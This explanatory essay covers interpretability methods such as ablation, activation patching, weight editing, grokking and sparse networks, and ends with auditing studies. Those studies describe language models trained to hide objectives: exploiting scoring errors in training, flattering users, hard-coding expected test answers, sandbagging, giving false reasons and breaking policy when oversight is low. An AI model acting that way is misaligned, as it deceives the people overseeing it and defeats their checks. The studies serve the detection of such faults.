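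Gradients can estimate the effect of ablating every head with one forward and one backward pass. But they describe only the effect of small changes, so they can miss a backup. If the two parts in the example supplied 3 and 2.9, the gradient for the weaker one would be exactly zero, just as for a part that does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that measurements of single parts in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

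One way to find backup heads is to measure each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name-mover heads, and look for heads whose effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Testing a model with 5,120 heads would take about 10,000 tests and cost $300. However, the investigator must already know which heads to remove.

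### What to put in place of an activation

Setting a neuron's activation to 0 does not necessarily turn it off, because 0 is just another value. Suppose the activation is 6 when a statement is true and 4 when it is false, and is never close to 0. Setting it to 0 puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, and the network's behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works.

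Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to measure this. They compare the neuron's value on a statement, a, with its value on a matched statement with the opposite truth value, a′. If m is the midpoint of the two and v is the value that the investigator puts in, then

dose = 2(m − v) ÷ (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it would have for the opposite statement. In the example, setting the neuron to 0 on a true statement gives a dose of 2 × (5 − 0) ÷ (4 − 6) = −5. On a false statement, the dose is +5. So setting the neuron to 0, which is supposed to remove it, sends a very strong "false" signal in both cases.

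Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many inputs. In the example the average is about 5, which is what the investigator wants. Wang and colleagues chose this method because ablating to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts rely on the average value as a constant. But the average of a long list of activations may be a combination that no input produces, and it won't always be the midpoint for a pair of statements.

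Resample ablation replaces the part's value with its value on another input, chosen at random. The part does take this value on that other input, but the value may never occur alongside the activations in the rest of the network. The result also depends on which input the investigator draws, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 different prompts for each ablation.

The choice of replacement value can change the result of an ablation. Language models rescale their activations before computing the final scores, so if an ablation shrinks the total activation, the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, examined one attention head on the tokens where it helped most. The total shrank on 91% of those tokens with resampling ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. In another head, zeroing a helpful output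 sometimes raised the score of the correct token. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the rescaling fixed.

### Does a damaged network repair itself?

McGrath and colleagues gave a model with seven billion weights 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated its layers one at a time. Ablating an attention layer often made a later one contribute more to the answer. Some late layers of neurons, which normally reduce the score of the most probable token, reduced it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

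McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, which leaves open why training would build in protection against damage that never happened during training.

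The network may not have repaired itself. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. This looks like a 70% repair, but the way the neuron responds to its input hasn't changed. Rushing and Nanda found neurons like this in several models. They also found that the rescaling described above could make up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they treat that figure as a rough guide.

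They found that a model could compensate fully for an ablated head on one token and hardly at all on the next. Sometimes it compensated so much that ablating a useful head improved the prediction. They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

Ahmad and colleagues think that it does. They tested four models of seven to nine billion weights on true and false statements. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the total effect on the verdict, and then varied those neurons' dose gradually instead of switching them off. If later parts were waiting for damage, they should stay the same until some threshold and then spring into action. Instead, their contributions changed in a nearly straight line:

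contribution = constant + slope × dose

Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these it was negative, meaning the component opposed the main neurons in the undamaged model and opposed them less as their signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. This is good evidence against an emergency response, at least for this task. But they chose components whose weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsehood, so the 81 aren't a representative sample of the network.

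Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads in GPT-2 small as dormant, but they measured these heads contributing 0.57 to the score difference before any ablation. This rose to 1.68 as the researchers removed more of the name movers. When they held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the model lost a further 0.57, so the extra contribution was helping the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads most similar to name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. "Backup" seems to cover several different behaviors, and only some of them involve a head taking on work it wasn't doing before.

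Either way, a small effect may mean that the part does little or that something else changed when the part was removed.

### A direction that does more than the whole

Investigators often patch only one direction of an activation, because features seem to be directions. If v is a direction of length one, they measure how far each activation extends along it (p) and swap only that amount:

patched activation = a(x) + (p(x′) − p(x))v

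Researchers may find v by training, searching for a direction that changes the model's answer when patched. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this search can go wrong.

An activation might consist of two numbers, where the output equals the second and nothing later in the network uses the first. Suppose the activation is (0, 0) on input x and (4, 0) on input x′. Patching the whole activation from x′ into x gives (4, 0) and leaves the output at 0, so this part of the network has nothing to do with the difference between the two inputs' outputs.

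Suppose we now patch along the diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71). The activation (4, 0) extends 2.83 along it, so the patched activation is 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (2, 2), and the output becomes 2. The patch has turned a difference in the first number, which does not affect the output, into a change in the second, which does affect it but was the same for both inputs. Makelov and colleagues call the second number dormant. In GPT-2 small, they found a direction of this kind that appeared to store the position of a name, in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the name task.

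They found a direction elsewhere in the same model that did represent this position and passed further tests, so they don't think investigators should give up patching directions.

There is another way to describe the same arithmetic. The diagonal direction has an effect of +2, and the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −2. Perhaps the network really does use both, and they normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this and find it unlikely, because their argument implies that similar directions exist in nearly every layer of neurons between two parts that communicate. Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation, according to Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*

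Tanyel and Ayvaz avoid this question by comparing the direction's effect with that of the whole activation. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of directions at right angles add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect, as in the example, where 2 + (−2) = 0. Published results often include directions with larger effects than the whole. On one benchmark, the typical score for a popular method of training directions was two to three times the score for patching the entire state.

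Most of the excess in these scores disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, from making the effect as large as possible to matching the effect the network itself produces. I therefore doubt that the excess is a fact about the network, though researchers had tended to read such scores as a sign that the method had isolated a concept especially well.

### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

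People also confuse changing an answer with finding its source when they edit weights. To find where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, for example, researchers can use causal tracing. They scramble the tower's name in the prompt, then restore activations from the normal run in one place at a time. If the model answers "Paris" again, the restored place looks important for recalling the fact.

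Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the success of an edit was essentially unrelated to where causal tracing located the fact. Established editing methods worked well in the early and middle layers even when tracing located the fact elsewhere. The result held across several models, datasets, editing methods and measures of success.

The three-neuron network shows how this can happen. Raising C's weight on A from 0.6 to 1.6 changed the output from 1 to 2, and raising C's weight on B from 0.8 to 2.8 does the same. Neither edit shows where the original answer was "stored". Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing gives some insight into how models store facts, but they conclude that an editor can't use it to choose which layer to change.

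Makelov and colleagues suggest a more specific mechanism. A common type of edit, called a rank-one edit, adds a simple pattern to a layer's weights:

W′ = W + ukᵀ

Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction has an approximately equivalent rank-one edit to a layer's weights. When the layer receives an activation h, the edit adds a vector u to its output, scaled by the overlap between h and a second vector k. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, even if the edited weights never stored the fact. This explains how editing in the wrong place could succeed, but it doesn't prove that every successful edit works this way.

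### Side effects

An investigator who edits a model usually wants to change one answer and leave the rest alone. The two edits to the small network changed its output for inputs of 1 and 2 equally well, so checking only that output would not distinguish them. For inputs of 2 and 1, however, editing the weight on A raises the output from 2.15 to 3.4, while editing the weight on B raises it to 5.65.

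The formula for a rank-one edit shows why side effects are hard to avoid in a large model. The edit leaves a layer's output unchanged only when the activation has no overlap with k. Features in superposition overlap slightly with many others, so an edit about the Eiffel Tower probably makes tiny changes to many unrelated computations, though most of these changes will never alter a word of the model's output.

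Edits can also change too little. Makelov and colleagues cite two studies in which editing a single fact often failed to change other facts that logically depend on it. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still give directions to it from the Louvre, as if it were still in Paris.

The size of the dose also matters in steering. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response was linear for doses between −1 and 1, the range of values that the neurons normally take. Beyond that range the response levelled off, so the effect of a small dose may be a poor guide to the effect of a large one.

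Some researchers measure side effects. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the backups their method had found, then measured how much the model's predictions changed on unrelated text. The change was 0.14 on a standard measure where 0 means no change. When they instead chose heads only by the size of their effect after the name movers were removed, the change was 0.47, so that method had picked heads the model also uses for other things.

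Anyone with the weights can make this kind of check, because the original model is still available for comparison. Running both versions of a 70-billion-weight model on a million prompts would cost about $60, at 3 cents per thousand prompts. This comparison should catch any common side effect, but it could easily miss one triggered by a rare phrase.

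## Systems open to every experiment: which ones were explained

Thompson never identified the timer in his evolved circuit, and one obstacle was that he could not measure everything on the chip. Researchers have also studied systems that offer the three advantages in full: a simulated microprocessor, programs that evolve inside a computer, and small neural networks. Some are now very well explained, but others are not, so something besides access must matter.

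### A microprocessor running Donkey Kong

The MOS 6502 is an old microprocessor that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's game console. A group of enthusiasts stripped the casing off several chips with hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. They could then simulate the chip in software accurately enough to run games written for it.

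In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used this simulation to test the methods of neuroscience. They treated the chip as a brain and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. Because people designed the chip, Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation of it looks like. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and switches on units such as an adder. The adder is made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors.

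The idea came from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in a 2002 essay whether a biologist could fix a radio. He suggested that biologists would get many identical radios, shoot metal particles at them from close range, and record which damaged parts went with which faults. He thought people understand a system when they can repair it.

Jonas and Kording damaged their chip more carefully, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and then checking whether each game still drew its first frame.

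| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

Forcing some transistors on stopped only Donkey Kong. These transistors help with simple operations such as addition, and presumably only Donkey Kong used that particular operation before its first frame, so it would be misleading to call them Donkey Kong transistors, as a neuroscientist might. The 1,565 transistors that had no effect when forced on are also hard to interpret, because forcing a transistor on changes nothing if it was already on whenever it mattered.

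The researchers also drew tuning curves, which neuroscientists use to show how a cell's activity varies with something the animal sees. They plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors switched on much more often at a certain brightness. The researchers showed five of these, and knew from the chip's design that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. The pattern probably arose because different stages of a game use different transistors and look different on the screen.

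Some methods did find real features of the chip. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. But they recognised the matches by comparing the six signals with 25 others whose purpose they already knew. They concluded that their results "stayed well short of what we would call a satisfying understanding", even with unlimited data.

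### Would better experiments have worked?

Starting a game uses many parts of the processor, so researchers can learn little from a blank screen about what the damaged part does. Jonas and Kording accept this. They think removing transistors would have been far more informative if they had also controlled the code the chip was running. They add that they could have looked for an adder if they had known that processors contain them.

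A one-bit adder shows what they meant. It takes two bits and produces a sum bit and a carry bit. Suppose the chip runs a program that only adds, and the damage stops the carry. Then 0 + 0, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 still come out right, but 1 + 1 gives 0 instead of 2, so an investigator can tell that the carry has failed. However, the investigator would only think of running that program after guessing that the chip adds binary numbers.

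Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, returned to the simulated chip. They disturbed each transistor that had a distinct pattern of activity and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. In one period, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs of transistors were cause and effect. They then used half of the chip's transistors to train a neural network to recognise such pairs from recordings of undisturbed activity. On the other half, the network outperformed Granger causality, a standard method that Jonas and Kording had used.

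A list of causes and effects still does not show that a group of transistors is an adder. Wang and Kording also used recordings of the same games, so they did not test whether better-chosen programs would have revealed what the parts were for.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that trained networks are a better test of neuroscience's methods than a microprocessor because they have more in common with brains. She also thinks it helps that nobody knows in advance how they work. Researchers who already know how a system works may credit a method with an explanation that came from their own knowledge. She would judge an explanation by whether it predicts the result of a new experiment.

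### Programs that evolved inside a computer

Unlike the 6502, which was designed, the digital organisms in the software system Avida are evolved artifacts. Each is a short program that copies itself, with occasional random errors, and competes with others for processing time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do nothing else useful.

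They ran a program faster if it performed any of nine logical operations. The largest reward, a 32-fold increase in speed, was for EQU, which compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. For example, 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The only logical operation among the available instructions was NAND, which gives 0 if both bits are 1, and 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five NANDs, so a program also needs instructions that move the right bits between them.

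EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The researchers studied one of these populations in detail and had a complete record of its ancestry. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. They replaced each in turn with an instruction that did nothing, and in 35 cases the program could no longer perform EQU. Of those 35 instructions, 22 were also needed for simpler operations.

The record showed that the mutation just before EQU appeared had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and reduced its fitness by more than half. This mutation might have survived by luck, because the next one was so valuable. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation, the researchers undid it in the first program that could perform EQU. The program lost EQU, so the harmful mutation had been necessary.

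They could also rerun evolution under different rules. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it. When they withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler operations, 124 of 360 populations still evolved it. EQU therefore depended on some simpler operations to build on, but not on any particular one or two.

The article explains well how EQU evolved, but not how the 35 instructions compute it, because the researchers were studying evolution. Their knock-outs show which instructions the program needs, much as Thompson's clamps showed which cells his circuit needed. Still, a patient person could trace the program by hand, since it has only 60 instructions.

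The knock-outs also missed some instructions. Across the 23 populations, the number of instructions that appeared necessary for EQU ranged from 17 to 43. The researchers suspected that 17 was too low because the shortest program they could write for EQU had 19. They found that the evolved program contained some redundancy, so removing one instruction at a time had not revealed everything it used. Nobody has a comparable figure for how many attention heads GPT-2 small should need to pick a name, so the same check isn't available there.

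### Adding on a circle

One of the most thoroughly explained trained networks does modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, except that the numbers run from 0 to 112 before starting again at 0. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* gives the example 55 + 71 = 13, because the ordinary total is 126 and 126 − 113 = 13.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network was of the same general type as a language model and, given the sizes of its layers, had about 226,000 weights. It quickly learned the training sums but got most of the others wrong. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly got almost all of the others right too. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

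The network's method is easiest to follow on a clock face numbered 0 to 11, with the numbers 30 degrees apart. Adding 9 and 5 means turning the hand 270 degrees from 0 and then another 150. The total is 420 degrees, or one full turn plus 60, so the hand points to 2.

The network represents each position by its cosine and sine. These are 0 and −1 for the number 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for the number 5. Two standard formulas combine them:

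cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the position of the number 2. The network then scores every possible answer, C:

score = cos(A + B) × cos C + sin(A + B) × sin C

The score is 1 for the right answer, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, which is on the opposite side of the clock.

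With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart. The right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too close to tell apart reliably. The network therefore uses five circles. Consecutive numbers are 14 places apart on the first circle, instead of one, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart on the others. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5, its neighbours score about −2, and every other wrong answer scores less than 5.

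The researchers found this method through white-box access to the network. One of them, Tom Lieberum, noticed that its activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. Nanda then used a Fourier transform, which separates a signal into waves of different frequencies, and found that the network relied almost entirely on five frequencies. It also helped that mathematicians had long ago worked out the formulas for adding angles.

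The researchers tested the explanation by changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output badly harmed performance, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70%. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas based on sines and cosines, the error rose by only 3%, and the network got just as many sums right. When they removed the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carried the sines and cosines, the error rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

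The explanation is not quite complete, since the formulas fit the other 79 neurons less well, but it is accurate enough to show what happened during training. The researchers tested earlier versions of the network on the five frequencies alone and found that the circular method began to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place by about 9,400. The sudden improvement came after that, as training removed the memorised answers, though the researchers could not have predicted when it would happen.

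Later researchers explained grokking as a competition between memorising and the more efficient general method. According to Barez and colleagues, this account predicted two new effects, which experiments then confirmed. In ungrokking, a network that has learned the general method loses it. In semi-grokking, the delayed improvement is only partial.

*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Zhong and others, who found that networks can do the same sums in different ways. Some use a method like Nanda's, called "Clock", and others use a less familiar one, called "Pizza". Knowing exactly what a network computes is therefore not enough to know how it computes it, and an explanation of one network needs to be tested again on another.

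### Networks made mostly of zeros

Most tasks have no tidy formula for researchers to recognise. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself simpler. They trained small language models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

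For each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, they then searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task with everything else held at its average value. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

One task was to close a quotation with the same type of mark, single or double, that opened it. The model needs only nine connections for this. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

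Another task was to choose between closing one bracket and closing two. The model averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, then checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15:

- A simple list with one open bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, so the model closes one bracket.
- A list inside another list, with two open brackets in 10 tokens, averages 0.2, so the model correctly closes two.
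- The same kind of nested list with two open brackets in 40 tokens averages 0.05, so the model wrongly closes one.

The explanation therefore predicts that long nested lists will cause the model to make a mistake, and they did. An extra open bracket in an earlier comment also made it close two brackets when it should have closed one. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake with long lists. This is stronger evidence than an ablation, because the researchers used the explanation to find failures in the complete model that they would otherwise have had little reason to look for.

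Sparse models, however, take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. They have begun to link sparse models to ordinary ones so that a change in the sparse model can be translated into a change in the ordinary one, but they call these results preliminary.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated much of this work and mostly found the same reduction in size. But searching for a small working part can also turn up one that does something the model doesn't do. Drori looked for a part that would follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when", which makes no sense in the sentences used, and found one with about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took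 about 10 nodes.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. The two people were of opposite sexes in every sentence used for the search, so a part of the model could succeed from the second name alone, by giving the opposite pronoun. The search often found a part that failed completely when both people were of the same sex, although the full model was right 81% of the time on those sentences. Such a part did not explain how the full model worked.

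Drori set the rest of the model to zero during the search, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which Drori thinks may give more faithful results. The bracket explanation is also better supported because it correctly predicted mistakes by the whole model. Still, finding a small part that performs a task well gives only a hypothesis about how the model performs it.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from randomly chosen weights instead of tasks. For each weight, a language model wrote descriptions of where in a text the weight mattered, such as near the words "called" and "shouted". The researchers then removed the weight and restored it only in the places that fitted the description. A description passed only if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere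 else recovered no more than 25%.

In two sparse models, descriptions of 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed reliably on new text, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description. Even a successful description explains when a weight matters without explaining what it contributes.

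### What made an explanation possible

| System | Size | Behaviour studied | Main hypothesis | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6502 processor | 3,510 transistors | Starting three games | None about the design | Comparison with the known design; the results fell well short of it |
| First program to perform EQU | 60 instructions | One logical operation | A harmful mutation was necessary | Undoing the mutation; EQU disappeared |
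| Modular-addition network | About 226,000 weights | All 12,769 sums | Numbers are positions on circles | Replacing neurons with formulas; accuracy did not change |
| Bracket-counting model | Seven nodes and four connections in the relevant part | Closing a list | The model averages open brackets | Long lists and stray brackets; both caused the predicted mistakes |

Small size helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a system can be explained. Nanda and colleagues worked out the addition network's method, even though it has about 64 times as many weights as the 6502 has transistors. Jonas and Kording's methods did not recover the chip's design. The network is easier to explain than its size suggests because most of its neurons do variations of the same calculation.

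Even tiny networks can be hard to explain without such repetition. In *AlgZoo* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that do simple, known tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC's standard for full understanding is demanding, but these networks have all three advantages and exact descriptions of their tasks, which suggests that a good hypothesis can still be hard to find.

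How precisely researchers can state what a system does also matters. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the method it uses, and the parts that carry it out. A cash register, for instance, adds prices. It may do so digit by digit, with carrying, using mechanical or electronic parts. Nanda and colleagues knew exactly what their network computed and only had to find the method and the parts. "Starts Donkey Kong" is a much worse description of what a processor computes, and "predicts the next token" gives few clues to the methods inside a large language model. He, Achterberg and colleagues think researchers have paid too little attention to what networks compute, compared with which parts do it.

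*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that the 6502 study lacked a theory of function. That seems right for the 6502, but Nanda and colleagues didn't start with the theory of circles. They got it from waves in the activations and then tested it by changing the network, so complete access helped with both steps. The same access to the 6502 produced many patterns, but few pointed to an adder.

The successful explanations also come from favourable cases. Nanda and colleagues studied a task with a neat mathematical solution, and their analysis still took a lot of manual work. Gao and colleagues chose the three tasks they explained in detail because the relevant parts looked simple, and they spent about a day on each. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

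## Tests of whether access helps investigators of language models

Large language models have no known design against which to check an explanation, unlike the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied. Researchers address this by planting something in a model and asking investigators to find it. If only some investigators have a particular tool, the difference in success rates between those with it and those without it is the tool's uplift.

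### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective its users would not want, which was to exploit errors in the automatic scoring used in training, and to conceal that objective. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

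This looks like strong evidence for deeper access, but we can't tell from the game which kind of access mattered. One of the techniques that worked was searching the training data, which doesn't require reading the weights. Also, only one team lacked access, and different people might have done better with the same prompts. In another game that year, Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

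Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later studies have mostly used language models as the investigators.

### AuditBench: 56 models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter their users, some quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expect.

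The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model had shown the behaviour in tests. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour or a method that also penalised confessions. They made one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment method, for a total of 56.

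The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. Once it had written 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 per model.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. In this tool, a second language model wrote the openings of many different texts, the model under investigation continued them, and the agent read the results. Outside the usual chat format, a model may write things it has learned not to tell a user. The next two tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. One made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the other forced the first words of its reply. All three count as black-box tools,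 but they need more control over the text than an ordinary chat window allows.

Five white-box tools did less well. One was a sparse autoencoder, and another was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The logit lens shows which tokens an intermediate layer already favours, and the other two tools steered the model. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

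| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average change in success with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Examples | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Examples | Less than 1 percentage point |
| Invented documents | Examples and penalties | Down 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Examples and penalties | Down 3.8 points |

Across all 56 models, these changes nearly cancel out. Much of the harm came from steering the model towards honesty, which reduced the agent's success to 22.3% because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. Judging from these figures, the other four white-box tools averaged roughly 3 points above chat alone.

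White-box tools could still make a large difference on a particular model. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of governments. The activation oracle reached 14 of 16, and two black-box tools reached 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped with that model, but making it write the user's messages did, because the invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

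*How to train your model organism* (2026) found similarly uneven results in models with planted clinical biases. All three white-box methods helped an agent recover biases about race, but steering made it worse at recovering biases about age.

On the hardest AuditBench models, which had learned from demonstrations and penalties, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their models most resembles a future model with a real hidden fault, so the 6.7-point gain in the first row of the table may not apply to such a model.

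### Good evidence that went unused

Some tools produced clear evidence of a hidden behaviour, yet the agent still didn't find it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In one set-up, the agent could ask the model to continue a text but had to write the openings itself, and in two-thirds of the runs it never asked. Its success rate in this set-up stayed at about 35%, compared with 58.0% when other software wrote the openings, even though both set-ups gave it the same access to the model.

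Tools could also distract the agent. In one set-up, it could read reports from an automated testing program called Petri. When it read them, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and many of its questions followed up ideas from the reports instead of its own. Overall, the agent scored 30.9% in this set-up, slightly worse than with no tool.

The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good clues. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't check whether the model was hard-coding the expected answers. It also misinterpreted black-box evidence. Petri's reports on another model described it growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, which was the hidden behaviour,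 but the agent took this for flattery.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available, and a stronger investigator might get more out of the same tools. It would probably also do better with chat alone, and these results don't show whether its performance would improve more with the tools or without them.

### When asking the model works just as well

A white-box tool can also appear useful only because no one tried to get the same information by prompting the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by controlling whether its models' statements about themselves were true.

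Researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, with each copy following a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. For example, a model might break a safety policy only when logging was off and oversight was low. A third of the models learned to state their real reasons, a third to state false ones, and a third to give none. An investigator saw ten decisions, proposed a rule, and scored a point for each of 90 further decisions that the rule predicted correctly.

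| What the investigator had besides the ten decisions | Model gives no reasons | Model gives true reasons | Model gives false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Whatever reasons the model gave when prompted | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching, a gradient-based method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| A traced circuit of features | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

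Asking the model worked best when its answers were truthful. When its answers were deceptive or gave no reasons, relevance patching added about four or five points. Neither the sparse autoencoder nor the traced circuit reliably helped.

Zhong and colleagues examined the tools' scores directly to see whether the tools or the investigator was at fault. In a model that decides whether to buy a car, a good tool should give the car's colour a high score if the decision depends on colour and a low score if it doesn't. Whether a fact was part of the model's decision rule explained about 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but at most 2.3% for the methods that weren't based on gradients. A model represents the colour of a car it has read about whether or not the colour affects its decision, so finding "red" in the activations is weak evidence that colour is part of the rule.

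These models had only two billion weights, and their rules were much tidier than most real causes of behaviour. Both should make the investigator's job easier, so the small gains are not encouraging. An automated research agent tried 78 variations over about 25 hours and improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

### CHIVE: explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Deliberately training a behaviour into a model can leave traces that a naturally arising behaviour wouldn't. For example, if a model has been trained to keep a word secret, that word may appear in its activations even when it isn't in the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, therefore looked for odd behaviour that models already had.

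The CHIVE system collects a model's answers to thousands of prompts and picks out surprising ones. An agent then edits the prompt, collects a new batch of answers, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. The agent usually tries 5 to 15 edits before writing an explanation, and a separate language model judges whether the experiments support it.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. The fraction is at least 0 and less than 1, so for randomNum(10, 2) the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 answers contained this kind of mistake.

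The agent suspected that the names were causing the mistake. When it changed max and min to a and b and kept everything else the same, the mistake rate fell from 87% to 3% (1 of 30 answers). The names "upper" and "lower" also caused the mistake, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma evidently relied on the meanings of the names instead of following the arithmetic.

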